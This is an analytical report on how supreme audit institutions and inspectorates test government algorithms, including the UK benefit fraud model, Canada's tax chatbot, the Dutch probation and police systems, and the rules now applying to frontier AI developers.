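| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds | 400 | 100 |
| Frauds that the model flagged | 280 | 70 |
| Honest applicants | 7,600 | 1,900 |
| Honest applicants that the model flagged | 380 | 285 |
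| Detection rate (share of frauds flagged) | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate (share of honest applicants flagged) | 5% | 15% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 42% | 20% |

The developers can truthfully report that the model catches 70% of frauds in both groups. But it flags honest applicants in group B three times as often as those in group A. Caseworkers will find fraud in about two in five of their checks on group A, compared with one in five on group B.

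Whether a model is fair depends on the measure. The detection rate matters to taxpayers, and it also matters for fairness if fraudsters in one group are caught less often than those in another. The false positive rate matters to honest people, who have to wait for their money and find documents to prove their case when they are wrongly flagged. An auditor checking for equal treatment should probably start with the false positive rate, as Riksrevisjonen did in its example of women and men wrongly selected for checks.

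Overall accuracy is the most familiar measure but the least useful here. The model classifies 92% of the 10,000 applicants correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would classify 95% correctly, because 95% are honest.

The agency could lower the false positive rate in group B by requiring a higher score before it flags anyone there. If it raised the threshold until the model flagged only 95 honest people in the group, the rate would fall to 5%. But the model would almost certainly miss some of the 70 frauds it now catches, so the detection rates would no longer match.

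A better model for group B could solve this, because both groups in the example have the same fraud rate, 5%. If the fraud rates differed, a better model wouldn't be enough unless it flagged no honest people. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 people in group B were frauds, and the model had the same error rates in both groups, catching 70% of frauds and flagging 5% of honest people. It would then flag 140 frauds and 90 honest people in group B, so 61% of those flags would be correct, against 42% in group A. To bring the share of correct flags down to 42%, it would have to flag 190 honest people in group B, or nearly 11% of them.

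An agency can pick whichever measure makes its algorithm look best, so the auditor should choose the measure, and give reasons for the choice, before seeing any results.

### How many cases a test needs

The 15% in the table comes from 1,900 honest people. If the auditor uses it to predict how the model will treat next year's applicants, it is an estimate, and chance limits its accuracy. The usual margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of cases. With p = 0.15 and n = 1,900, the margin is about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 13.4% and 16.6%.

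If the auditor can investigate only 100 honest people from group B and finds that 15 were wrongly flagged, the margin grows to 7 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 22%. If five of 100 honest people from group A were wrongly flagged, the margin would be about 4 points. The gap between the groups could then be anywhere from 2 to 18 points. To halve a margin, the auditor needs four times as many cases.

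Detection rates are harder to measure because fraud is rare. Group B has only 100 frauds, so its detection rate of 70% has a margin of error of 9 percentage points even with data on everyone. The equal detection rates that the developers would advertise are therefore less certain than the inequality between the groups. An auditor without existing data would have to investigate about 2,000 randomly chosen people in group B to find 100 frauds.

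In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 honest people in each group, a difference between 5.0% and 5.3% would be significant, although it affects three people in a thousand. Auditors therefore need to report the size of a gap as well as whether it is significant.

The formula also assumes that the auditor draws cases at random. Agencies usually investigate only the people their model has flagged, so, like the Australian tax office with its strike rates, they don't learn how many frauds the model missed. They also can't calculate the false positive rate properly, because they don't know how many of the unflagged people were honest. To find out, they have to check some people the model didn't flag.

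### The UK's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions does check such people. It pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and new claimants can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. In 2024–25 it paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, according to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Since May 2022, a machine learning model has scored advance requests for fraud risk.

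The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes a model that learns from past claims and scores new requests. If a request scores above a threshold, the department holds back the payment until a caseworker has reviewed it. Caseworkers get a mixture of high-risk requests and requests from a control group, and they don't know the scores or whether the model generated a referral. This is a good design because caseworkers who knew the scores might look harder at high-scoring requests and find more fraud there, which would make the model seem better than it is.

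The National Audit Office has been asking about bias in this model since at least 2023. According to an information request to the National Audit Office (2024), it had reported that early fairness results from the Department for Work and Pensions were largely inconclusive, with some evidence of bias towards older claimants. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the department was then running a fairness analysis every week. In the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2023), the Comptroller and Auditor General recommended that the department commit to regularly publishing summaries of its bias assessments and of any effect on customer service.

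The department did another analysis in early 2024 but kept it private, arguing that publication would help fraudsters. The department told Parliament that the results raised no immediate concerns of discrimination. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal analysis under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee got a private briefing in June 2025, and the department published an assessment the next month, two years after the office's recommendation.

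UK equality law protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex, but the published assessment could analyse only age. Claimants have to give their date of birth, but they answer questions about most other characteristics in an optional questionnaire. The department analyses a characteristic only if it has data on at least 70% of people, and too few of the claimants the model referred had given usable answers.

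The made-up model helps to explain this caution. Suppose every honest person in group B whom the model did not flag fills in the questionnaire, but half of the 285 honest people it flagged decline. More than 92% of honest people in the group would have answered, yet the false positive rate would appear to be 8% instead of 15%. The department is right to look at the response rate among referred claimants. But as a result, nobody outside the department can tell whether the model treats disabled people fairly, and the earlier analysis had found a disparity there. The department should not let missing answers end the matter for good. It could, for example, put more effort into collecting the data from a smaller random sample.

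For each age and nationality group, the department compared how often the model referred people with how often caseworkers then confirmed fraud. It found that the model referred too many people aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals relative to the confirmed fraud. Age is the only protected characteristic that the model uses directly, because it can affect the size of the advance. It is therefore also the only one that an auditor could easily test with altered cases, by changing a claimant's date of birth and comparing the scores.

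The same comparison would have exposed the problem with the made-up model, which flags 18% of group B and 8% of group A although both have the same fraud rate. The comparison doesn't measure how many frauds the model misses in each group. To measure that, the department would have to break down its control group in the same way.

The department found that the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomised control group, and concluded that it was reasonable to keep using it. This ratio doesn't show how many of the people referred were honest. It would be the same if fraud were found in 2% of randomly checked requests and 6% of the model's referrals, or in 25% and 75%. In the first case, 94 of every 100 people referred would be honest. The median payment delay for honest people who were referred was one day, the same as for the department's other fraud checks,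 but they also had to find extra evidence.

The department estimates that the model saved £4.4 million in the three years to March 2025. This is small compared with overpayments of Universal Credit, which the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts at an estimated £6.7 billion for 2025–26 alone. The department can't say what the model cost, because it doesn't separate that from its other spending on data analysis. Its most senior official told MPs in a letter, quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high-risk. The 2026 report discusses the causes of fraud and error at length but doesn't mention the model, so the office's most recent published findings on the model are in its 2025 study.

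A comparison with random checks can mislead if the targeted and random checks count errors differently. Another of the department's programmes reviews existing Universal Credit claims, which it selects mostly with simple rules. In 2024–25, 20% of these reviews found a mistake, compared with 24% of claims in the department's yearly random sample. The department says the reviews look for larger errors, while the sample counts any error of 10p or more. Its equality analysis found that targeting improves the result by about 12 percentage points. Applying the same threshold to both sets of cases would show whether targeting does better than random selection, and by how much.

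The UK auditors have gone beyond reading documents when auditing human decisions. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2025) describes how the Comptroller and Auditor General tested a sample of cases to see whether the department had correctly decided who was to blame when a claimant received too little. He disagreed with some of the decisions, but not enough to matter for the total of £3.7 billion.

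Tests of a fraud model should include a check of the human decisions it learns from, because its accuracy is also measured against them. The office noted in 2023 that deciding whether a claimant meant to deceive is inevitably a judgement. If caseworkers are quicker to suspect foreign claimants, the model will learn that bias from the records, and a fairness test that uses the same records will make the referrals look justified.

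### The Canadian chatbot

For the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors tested the accuracy of the tax agency's answers without needing its data. They phoned the agency 167 times between February and May 2025 and asked general tax questions. Agency staff answered accurately 54% of the time on business taxes, 56% on benefits and 17% on individual taxes.

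The auditors also asked Charlie, a chatbot that had been on the agency's website since February 2020, six questions. It answered two correctly, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes Charlie as rule-based, not generative.

Six questions are too few to measure Charlie's accuracy well. Even if they were a random sample of what taxpayers ask, its true accuracy could lie anywhere between about 4% and 78%. News reports that it was right "about one-third of time" describe the test correctly, but the result is little evidence of how often the chatbot answers the public correctly. The test also doesn't show that Charlie was better than the staff at individual tax questions, although it scored 33% and they scored 17%.

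Still, the test was good enough for the auditors, who only had to find out whether the chatbot was reliable. If Charlie had been right 95% of the time, the chance of four or more wrong answers out of six would have been less than one in 10,000. Even at 80%, it would have been under 2%. A small test can be enough to reject a claim that a service works well, but an auditor who wants to measure how badly it works, or whether it has improved since last year, needs a few hundred questions. These should come from real enquiries, since questions that auditors write themselves may be harder than what people usually ask.

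By posing as users, the auditors could also compare the chatbot with human staff, whom they asked general tax questions in the same audit. The comparison showed Parliament that replacing the chatbot with a phone call wouldn't necessarily help.

The Canada Revenue Agency had meanwhile built a generative chatbot. The agency told Parliament that by early November this chatbot would draw on more than 18,000 of its web pages, up from 6,000 (*Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*, 2025). The test of Charlie does not show how well the new chatbot works, so auditors would have to run a new test. They would have to ask each question several times, because a generative system can give different answers to the same question.

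### The Dutch probation formulas

The most revealing test of government algorithms so far came from outside the audit institutions. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (February 2026), the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate's first investigation of algorithms, examined four that the probation service uses to estimate whether people will reoffend. The inspectorate found no software faults in the three that assess male sex offenders, but doubted whether they suited Dutch offenders.

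The fourth was OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. Probation officers enter thirteen characteristics of a suspect or convicted person, such as age, income and drug use. OxRec then gives a probability that the person will reoffend within one or two years, and labels the risk low, medium or high. Officers used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024 when advising prosecutors and judges.

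The inspectors found three mistakes in the software:

- The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who were not in prison. Estimates were therefore too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.
- The software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there. Because of the swap, this mistake did them no further harm.
- The weight for drug problems in the estimate of general reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571, so the software underestimated the risk for drug users.

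The probation service had also left out two characteristics that were in the original design. One was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The software assumed that nobody had one, so its estimates were too low for people who did. The other was migration background, which the service removed to avoid discrimination. Instead of retraining the model without it, the developer gave everybody 30.75% of the weight that a migrant would have received, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data were migrants.

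The inspectors found the mistakes by comparing the program's source code and its functional design, the document that tells programmers what to build, with the formulas and weights that OxRec's developers had published in scientific journals. The version control system, which keeps every past edition of the code, showed that the mistakes had been there since the service introduced OxRec in 2018.

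To measure the effect, the inspectors then generated every possible combination of answers to OxRec's questions, more than 2.9 million. For each one, they calculated the risk as the developers had intended and as the probation service's software actually did it. This new test used invented cases, so it needed no personal data. It was possible because OxRec has few questions, each with a limited number of answers. Listing every possible input would be impossible for a system that reads photographs or free text.

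For general reoffending, 21% of the combinations got the wrong risk label. The label was too low in 14% of all combinations and too high in 7%. For violent reoffending, about 6% got the wrong label.

The 21% is a share of possible combinations of characteristics, not of real people. A 70-year-old woman with a violent record and a high income counts as much as a young man with a drug problem, although the probation service sees far more people like him. Both the inspectorate and the press lost this distinction. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) refers to approximately a quarter of the recommendations, and DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) says the system got it wrong 20% of the time.

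The direction of the errors may be misleading too. The inspectors found that the software underestimated the risk of general reoffending in 75% of combinations, and the coverage focused on the danger to society. But three of OxRec's four categories for time spent in prison are for six months or more, so three-quarters of the combinations describe people whose risk the swapped formula understated. This probably explains most of the 75%. The probation service also advises on many suspects who have not been convicted and people who have not been in prison, and the software may more often have exaggerated their risk.

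The probation service could find out by running both versions on its records of real clients, which would weight each combination by how often it occurs. This would not show how far the wrong numbers had influenced advice or sentences, which the inspectors did not examine. Officers' final judgements agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases, and the inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mention its estimates.

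**Bias.** The inspectors checked OxRec's questions against a framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, but did not compare its results for different ethnic groups. The framework classes neighbourhood score and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. Using such variables is lawful only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the predictions. The probation service had never compared OxRec with and without these variables. It had offered reassurance that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0–2% on average, but an effect that small is also an argument for dropping the score.

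An auditor working only from files would have found that the service had no data protection impact assessment for the four algorithms, no single person or body in charge of them, no periodic validation and too few software tests. Under the method the Netherlands Court of Audit used for its nine algorithms, gaps like these would probably have meant a high remaining risk and a failing result. The auditor would have recommended better testing, and somebody might then have found the swapped formulas.

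But the auditor would not have known that the numbers were wrong, and the validation study in the file might even have been reassuring. Before the service introduced OxRec, the developers had tested how well it separates people who reoffend from those who don't, using the records of 15,401 Dutch people. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't reoffend. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. OxRec got 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, which the inspectorate calls limited. The developers also found that OxRec overestimated the risk for Dutch people, so they scaled everyone's estimates down. These tests covered the published formula, but the probation service's programmers then built software that differed from it.

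To catch the mistake on paper, an auditor would have had to compare the code or the functional design with the journal article line by line, which few auditors would do without a reason to be suspicious. A simpler test would have been to enter an invented client's details into the probation service's software and calculate the same client's risk from the published formula. The inspectors found that the software's estimate was never exactly right, so almost any invented client would have exposed the fault.

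## What governments did after the audits

Most SAIs can only recommend changes, so an audit has little effect unless somebody acts on it. To press for action, auditors publish their recommendations along with the minister's written reply, and members of parliament can question the minister about both. Auditors can later track which recommendations are still open, or audit the same subject again. The Netherlands Court of Audit has done all of this for algorithms since 2021, and the public record covers one police system from its failure in a 2022 audit to its withdrawal in 2025.

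### The first Dutch reply

The State Secretary for the Interior answered the Netherlands Court of Audit's first report on algorithms on 22 December 2020, shortly before it came out. He accepted the conclusions and called the six recommendations constructive, but committed to rather little. The court printed a summary of his answer and its own response at the back of the report.

The court had asked ministries to document their agreements on algorithms, especially with outside suppliers, and to keep checking that everyone honoured them. He replied that ministries had already reached detailed agreements, and cited a national action plan for AI, a policy letter on public values and safeguards for data analysis. None of these is a contract with the supplier of a particular algorithm. The court also wanted lawyers and ethicists involved in development. He wrote that cooperation between disciplines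 was standard procedure, but the court answered that its auditors had not seen enough of it in practice. He agreed that IT general controls were crucial, but wanted to balance them against the workload they cause.

His one good objection was that the court had generalised from three algorithms. The court's next audit partly answered it. In May 2022, after examining nine algorithms, the court repeated two of its six recommendations, on supplier agreements and IT controls. The first reply had been vague on both. But sixteen months is not long to renegotiate a contract or rebuild access controls, and the court had chosen the nine algorithms partly for their risk. The repeated recommendations show that the problems persisted in some organisations, but this does not mean that ministries had ignored the advice.

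### What "immediate action" meant

When the second report came out, the Netherlands Court of Audit announced that its findings had prompted the State Secretary for Digitisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, to take immediate action. According to the interior ministry's letter to the court, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), she asked the ministries whether organisations could responsibly keep using the six failing algorithms while they fixed the faults. Chief information officers and privacy officers were to judge this. The answer was yes in all six cases, and van Huffelen wrote that this gave her enough certainty for the time being.

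| Organisation | Why it kept the algorithm | What it had changed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| National Office for Identity Data | An official makes the final decision on each photograph; travellers with poor photographs can have trouble at borders | Did the missing data protection assessment; supplier may no longer change the algorithm without telling the office |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Stopping would delay or prevent Covid-19 support for businesses | Resolved the privacy finding; took extra measures on three others |
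| Benefits department | Its general IT safeguards also cover this system | Signed an agreement accepting the risks |
| Police | The forecasts concern areas, not individuals | Blocked some data on arrival |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Other agencies could search only for exact matches and might register people twice | Supplier to meet the government's security baseline by the end of 2022 |
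| Social Insurance Bank | Staff review every refusal, so the faults do not harm citizens | Unspecified measures to meet the framework |

Some of these changes were substantial. The passport-photo office had no data protection assessment when the court examined it, but had one by the time of the letter. Its new rule on supplier changes also addressed one of the court's main worries, that the office no longer knew what its own algorithm did.

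Other answers mostly restated positions that the court had already rejected. The Benefits department argued that general safeguards for its whole IT environment protected the housing benefit algorithm too, although the court had asked for controls aimed at the algorithm itself. The Social Insurance Bank argued that the framework was mainly meant for self-learning algorithms and that its own algorithm was a simple set of rules. But the court had criticised the bank's IT controls, which matter just as much for simple rules, and had tested the framework on a decision tree a year earlier.

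In several cases, security and information officers from an organisation or its ministry decided whether the organisation's weak controls were tolerable. They may well have been right, since they knew the systems and nobody had found a wrong decision. But no outsider repeated the assessment, and some of the supporting evidence was weak. For instance, the passport-photo office reported that it had received no complaints about the algorithm. People whose photographs are refused have little reason to suspect the software, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that it treats everyone alike.

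### The police and the migration directorate

The court welcomed van Huffelen's intervention but noted that several organisations seemed to disagree with her. It called the replies from the police and the Directorate-General for Migration worrying, and suggested that the responsible minister ask both to deal with the risks, because these could affect citizens.

The migration directorate had described a project to improve its supplier's security, but the police contested the audit itself. They objected that their Crime Anticipation System makes no decisions about individuals, and that the court's chart wrongly made it look as risky as systems that do. They also said that the court had applied the wrong law, using the GDPR instead of the Police Data Act, which governs this kind of police data.

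Two members of parliament, Mutluer and Van Baarle, raised the matter with the justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius. In the second of their two written exchanges that year (Mutluer, Van Baarle and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022), the minister agreed with the police that the two laws exclude each other, so nobody can test police processing against the GDPR. But she conceded that it was impossible to predict whether applying the right law would have changed the outcome. The objection about the law is the police's best, but it concerns only the privacy questions. Whichever law applies, the police had not checked their forecasts for bias.

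In the first exchange, in June 2022, the minister saw no need to switch the system off (Mutluer, Van Baarle and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022). She said that the court had rated 23 of the police's measures as fully effective, and that in most of the other cases the police had taken the measure but not recorded it well enough. She nevertheless asked the police to check the model and its data for bias again and to keep better records of these checks. A police working group was following up the court's recommendations, and the police had begun working with the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam on a method for detecting bias in algorithms.

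The exchanges also produced the first detailed answer to the court's worry that heavy policing of a neighbourhood would lead to more recorded crime there, and so to more policing. The minister explained that the system relied mainly on crimes that citizens had reported, not on offences that officers had found on patrol, so sending more officers to a street would add little to the data. This design is sensible, but she acknowledged that citizens' reports could also be biased, and that the police were still investigating whether the two kinds of record had become mixed.

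It was also incomplete, at least by the end of the system's life. *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the system's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, describes how it worked. The system divided each police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted recent incidents of a given crime over twelve weeks and the known suspects of that crime who lived nearby. It then used logistic regression, a statistical model, to turn these counts into the probability of another incident. Who becomes a known suspect depends partly on whom the police investigate, so the suspect count could still make the forecast reflect past policing.

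In November 2022, 160 local police teams were using the system for burglary, 114 for theft from vehicles and 71 for youth nuisance. Each team could choose at most four types of crime.

### The parliamentary answers of October 2022

The parliamentary committee on digital affairs sent its own questions on the audit on 8 June 2022. In July it asked for answers straight after the summer recess. On 29 September the committee's clerk reminded van Huffelen that the answers had still not arrived (Boeve, 2022, *Rappel*). She replied on 7 October, almost five months after the report came out.

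The Tweede Kamer, the lower house, published her answers in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022). Asked about the police's dismissive response, she passed on the justice minister's view that it had not been dismissive. The junior justice minister responsible for migration still could not see why the court treated a simple search function as a high risk, or how it could be biased. Even so, he accepted that outsourcing the work did not relieve him of responsibility, and promised an impact analysis of the algorithm under the GDPR and the court's framework.

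Van Huffelen also said she did not know how many government algorithms made decisions automatically, or how many were self-learning. She reported that nobody had told her of any incident caused by poor IT management of an algorithm. But organisations could easily have missed such incidents, since six of the nine had been unable to say who had access to their systems.

The state secretary's plans were mostly for government as a whole. She was preparing a common framework for using algorithms, which would draw on the court's, and had asked the government's internal auditors to examine the quality of IT management. On the same day she sent parliament a general letter on algorithms, Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022), which covers the supervisory role of chief information officers. These measures may do more good than repairing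 six systems would, but they make it harder for parliament to see whether those systems have been repaired.

The court had promised to track every recommendation. Besides its progress monitor, it uses parliament's budget debates to do this. Algemene Rekenkamer (2024), a letter on the social affairs ministry's budget, starts with the status of the court's earlier recommendations so that MPs have them at hand during the debate. A later court report on the same ministry looks back at previous audits and examines a new algorithm, which the Employee Insurance Agency uses to assess the risk that someone is to blame for their own unemployment.

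### The algorithm register

The clearest change across government was the public algorithm register. In 2021 hardly any ministry had a complete list of its algorithms. In October 2022 van Huffelen promised that the many algorithms that had recently been examined would be in a register by the end of the year, with more to follow. Van Huffelen also said the cabinet intended to make registration a legal requirement.

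Progress after that was slow. Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that the register contained only 5% of the AI systems that organisations reported to the court, though these included experiments and abandoned systems.

The audits probably contributed to the register, but they were not its main cause. Van Huffelen linked it to two parliamentary motions and to the then-proposed EU AI Act, which would require registration of high-risk systems. The court's 2022 report mentions that a register could improve transparency, citing Amsterdam's, but does not include one in its four recommendations.

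The Algorithm Register has been useful for at least one system. In June 2024, its entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* still listed the system as in use. By 12 December 2025, the police had changed the status to out of use, so anyone who checked would have known more than two months before the newspaper NRC reported, on 24 February 2026, that the police had quietly dropped it.

### The end of the crime forecasting system

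According to the register, which lists the system's dates as October 2015 to December 2025, the police decided after one of their regular evaluations to phase it out from 1 December 2025. David van Weel, the next justice minister to answer questions on it, gave fuller reasons in March 2026 in another written exchange with an MP (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026).

About a year and a half earlier, the police had begun to govern AI more strictly, which included checking the legal, technical and ethical quality of their algorithms. Under that process, the criteria they had originally set for the forecasting system no longer met current standards. The police concluded that fixing the shortcomings would take more effort than it was worth. Van Weel said that the system had helped several teams, but that its exact operational value was unclear. The MP, El Abassi, had asked whether it was true that the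 system never had clear goals, measurable criteria for success or formal quality standards. Van Weel did not deny it, and answered that the results of preventive measures are generally hard to measure.

Neither the register nor the minister mentions the Court of Audit. The system closed three and a half years after it failed the audit, but that does not prove the audit caused the closure. Amnesty International had criticised the system, MPs kept asking about it, and the AI Act had brought in strict requirements for some kinds of crime prediction. The system's usefulness was also doubtful, so it might have closed anyway once somebody had to justify the cost of bringing it up to standard.

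The evidence for an indirect effect is better. The police had been receiving neighbourhood statistics that included the percentage of residents of non-Western origin. They did not use that figure in the forecasts, and they stopped accepting it after talks with the court's auditors. The minister said in June 2022 that the talks had led to this decision. According to Van Weel, the system stopped using any of the national statistics office's neighbourhood data after 2022, but he gave no reason.

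The audit's influence is less certain in the case of the impact assessment. In 2022 the police maintained that the law did not require one, yet by early November, when the minister answered the second set of questions about the audit, they had taken the first steps towards one. By June 2024 the register listed a human rights impact assessment for the system. That assessment may have fed into the review that ended the system, though no published document connects the two. The audit and the questions that followed most likely forced the police to examine the system more closely, and so made it harder to defend when their standards rose.

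If the audit did contribute, it did so slowly, because local teams could go on using the forecasts for three and a half years. The minister requested a bias check, but the answers that followed did not give its result. The people who lived in the squares on the map still don't know whether the system treated them unfairly.

### The cost of switching a system off

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) never asked for any of the six algorithms to be shut down. It warned that shutting one down has drawbacks, and its main example was the Social Insurance Bank's 2019 pilot for spotting misuse of care budgets. The court's English announcement describes this as the bank withdrawing its algorithm for assessing personal budget applications, but according to the full report, the health minister stopped the pilot because the law did not yet allow a national version.

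The problem in this case was therefore a missing legal basis, not an audit that went too far. The minister expected to decide by the end of 2020 whether to seek a change in the law, but had still not decided by early 2022. In the meantime, the bodies that grant care budgets had to do a good deal of work manually and lacked warnings that would have helped them act against misuse. The court did not estimate how much fraud went undetected as a result, or how many innocent people the scan would have put under suspicion. Losing the scan plausibly caused harm, but that harm has not been measured, and the scan was a promising trial rather than a proven service.

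The figures for the Enterprise Agency's Covid-19 support are much better. Van Huffelen told parliament that the agency had handled 722,000 applications and paid out more than €8 billion. It decided 49% within a week and 96% within eight weeks. Without the risk model, it would have needed more than 400 extra specialist staff during the busiest weeks, or roughly 252,000 hours. That is about 21 minutes per application, which does not seem exaggerated for checking a company's turnover against its tax returns.

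The estimate came from the ministry that had to defend the model, and it measures speed, not whether the agency paid the right amounts, a question the court had found unanswered. Still, it is a strong argument against switching off a system during an emergency over weak access controls. The police, by contrast, could not say what their system added, so little was lost by withdrawing it, and they could probably have paused it in 2022 while they looked for bias.

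### Accepted recommendations in the UK and the US

A minister's acceptance of a recommendation is a poor guide to what happens next, in the UK as well as the Netherlands. The UK government accepts or partly accepts nearly all of the National Audit Office's recommendations, but the Department for Work and Pensions took two years to publish a fairness assessment after the office asked for regular summaries in 2023.

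In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that agencies correct their AI inventories. In 2025, it found that agencies were reporting more uses of AI, but the increase may reflect both better reporting and new use, so it doesn't show how well agencies followed the recommendation. To find out, an auditor would have to check whether agencies had corrected the entries that GAO found faulty.

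Repeating the original test is the surest way to follow up an audit. The Netherlands Court of Audit did not publish a second assessment of the six systems against the same framework. It relied on replies and on new audits of other systems. An SAI with limited staff can reasonably prefer to examine something new, but the public then has to rely on the owners' claims that they fixed the old faults.

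### Whether the audits lent credit to bad systems

The Dutch Court of Audit failed six of the nine systems it audited, named them, and publicly criticised two of the replies. The Dutch case therefore does not fit the crude form of audit-washing, in which a friendly auditor approves whatever it is shown.

The justice minister used parts of a critical audit to defend the police system it criticised. She told MPs that the audit court had found no variables in the system that encourage discrimination and had rated 23 measures as effective. Both statements were correct, but the court had also said that it could not rule out bias, because the police had not checked for it. She also quoted the Justice and Security Inspectorate's praise for the system's clear code, while noting that the inspectorate had given no opinion on the court's concerns. Clear code makes it easier to look for bias, but it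 is not evidence that there is none.

The internal reviews of May 2022 carried a similar risk, because the government could say that experts had judged all six failing algorithms fit for continued use, and few readers would realise that those experts worked for the organisations or their ministries.

However, the audit gave the MPs Mutluer and Van Baarle specific faults to ask about, and their questions got more information from the police than the police had given in their first reply. In June the minister admitted that indirect discrimination could not be ruled out.

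The systems that passed deserve as much attention as those that failed, because they attract fewer questions. The Benefits Intelligence Agency, which alerts municipalities to possible irregularities in welfare payments, met all of the court's requirements. It sends a signal, for example, when a claimant seems to be receiving welfare from two municipalities at once. When MPs asked how often the signals were correct, van Huffelen replied that there were no figures on that or on how often municipalities acted on them. Partly because of the court's audit, the social affairs ministry had asked the agency whether it could find out more.

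## Applying documentation and accountability methods to frontier developers

A company that trains a frontier model produces much the same records as a ministry that runs a fraud model: design papers, test results, contracts, and lists of who can change the code. Most of the methods SAIs use to check these records would also work on a developer's. But an SAI has no right to demand records from a private laboratory, and developers' existing duties are to other bodies.

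### Which rules are in force

The European Union's rules go furthest. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give the regulator that documentation on request. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries "systemic risk". The developer must then also evaluate the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have covered new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, ask for access to source code, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

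The EU's code of practice sets out in detail how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Each new frontier model requires a public report, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that because companies hold much of the expertise, the state lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. New York and Illinois have followed with similar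 frameworks.

No federal law imposes comparable duties. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a separate accord with the White House in September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

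| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who can check the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| EU code of practice | In use, but voluntary | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | An office in the state's financial regulator |
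| US framework for access before release | Voluntary | Federal government, if the developer agrees |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor that the developer hires |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside the company |

### Records inside the company

**Inventory.** Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold, and the Commission publishes a list of such models. This list should be more complete than the Dutch algorithm register, because there are far fewer models and they are hard to hide. But what gets listed still depends on definitions, as it did in the surveys of ministries. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that one federal draft, the Great American AI Act, covers only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue. *The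 best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* notes that this would exclude a large, well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet, such as Ilya Sutskever's.

Models that a company uses only internally, and the environments in which it tests them, are another gap. An auditor could look for missing entries by going through the records of large computing jobs and checking which model each one produced. A company is unlikely to lose the bill for thousands of chips, even if it loses track of the experiment that used them.

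The signatories of the accord have promised to assign responsibility by set dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

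An auditor can check accountability as the Netherlands Court of Audit did, by asking for the name of the person responsible and then asking that person for evidence. This would matter most where a developer relies on outside firms for testing, since the Dutch ministries lost oversight of their algorithms when suppliers ran them.

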